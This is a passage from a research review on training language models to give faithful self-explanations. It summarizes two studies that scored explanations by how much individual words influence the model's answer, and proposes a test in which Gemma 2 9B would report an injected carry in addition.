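Two other studies tried to train better explanations without looking inside the model. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, asked models to name the word that mattered most to a decision, such as "hate" in "I hate waking up early". They counted the explanation as faithful if the decision changed once they had blacked out that word. For training, they found the most influential word w in a text x by measuring how far the probability of the model's answer ŷ fell without it:

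influence of w = p(ŷ given x) − p(ŷ given x without w)

When models classified short messages as positive or negative, training raised the share of faithful explanations from 12% to 30% in a 7-billion-parameter model and from 14% to 25.5% in a larger one. Even the explanations used for training were faithful only 34% and 30% of the time, respectively, because often no single word could change the decision. Training on one style of explanation, such as naming a word, also improved others, such as rewriting the sentence to reverse the decision.

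In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) inserted a word into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. They rewarded the model for mentioning the word in its explanation if it had changed the answer, and for leaving it out if it hadn't. The correlation between the word's effect on the answer and whether the model mentioned it rose from near zero to 0.54 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.40 in Qwen3-8B.

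They also trained models just to answer yes or no when asked whether the inserted word had changed their answer. Llama's correlation on this task rose from about zero to 0.54. But when these models were asked to explain their answers in their own words, they often wrote that the word had made no difference. So a model can learn to detect an influence without learning to mention it, and developers may have to train models to give the kind of report they want.

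Cheah and colleagues warn that they recorded which words mattered before training began, so some of the improvement may have come from the model's decisions moving towards those records. Neither study compared the models' explanations with an outsider's guesses, so the explanations may have improved because the models learned which words usually matter.

### What a test on sums would need

None of this research seems to include a model that names the algorithm it used to add. Dalton's study of Olmo-3-7B is related, since it looks for carries both inside the model and in its written steps, but it doesn't ask the model to name its method.

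Gemma 2 9B would suit such a test well, because Baeumel and colleagues' intervention on 347+231 makes it add a carry that the sum doesn't require. A researcher could repeat the intervention and ask the model whether it had carried into the hundreds. An outsider who saw only "347+231" would say no.

The conversation should show the normal answer, 578, whatever the model was about to write. Otherwise, if the extra carry led the model to write 6 as the first digit, an outsider could notice that 3+2 is 5 and infer a carry. Showing 578 every time would make the text identical with and without the extra carry, so a report that changed with the carry would contain something an outsider couldn't have guessed.

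Gemma might well fail without training, as most models did when asked to report changes to their activations. Researchers could then apply Tang and colleagues' training method to sums with and without an added carry, and test Gemma on new sums. They should also include odd prompts and unrelated disturbances, because a model that has learned only to notice tampering might say "I carried" after any of them.
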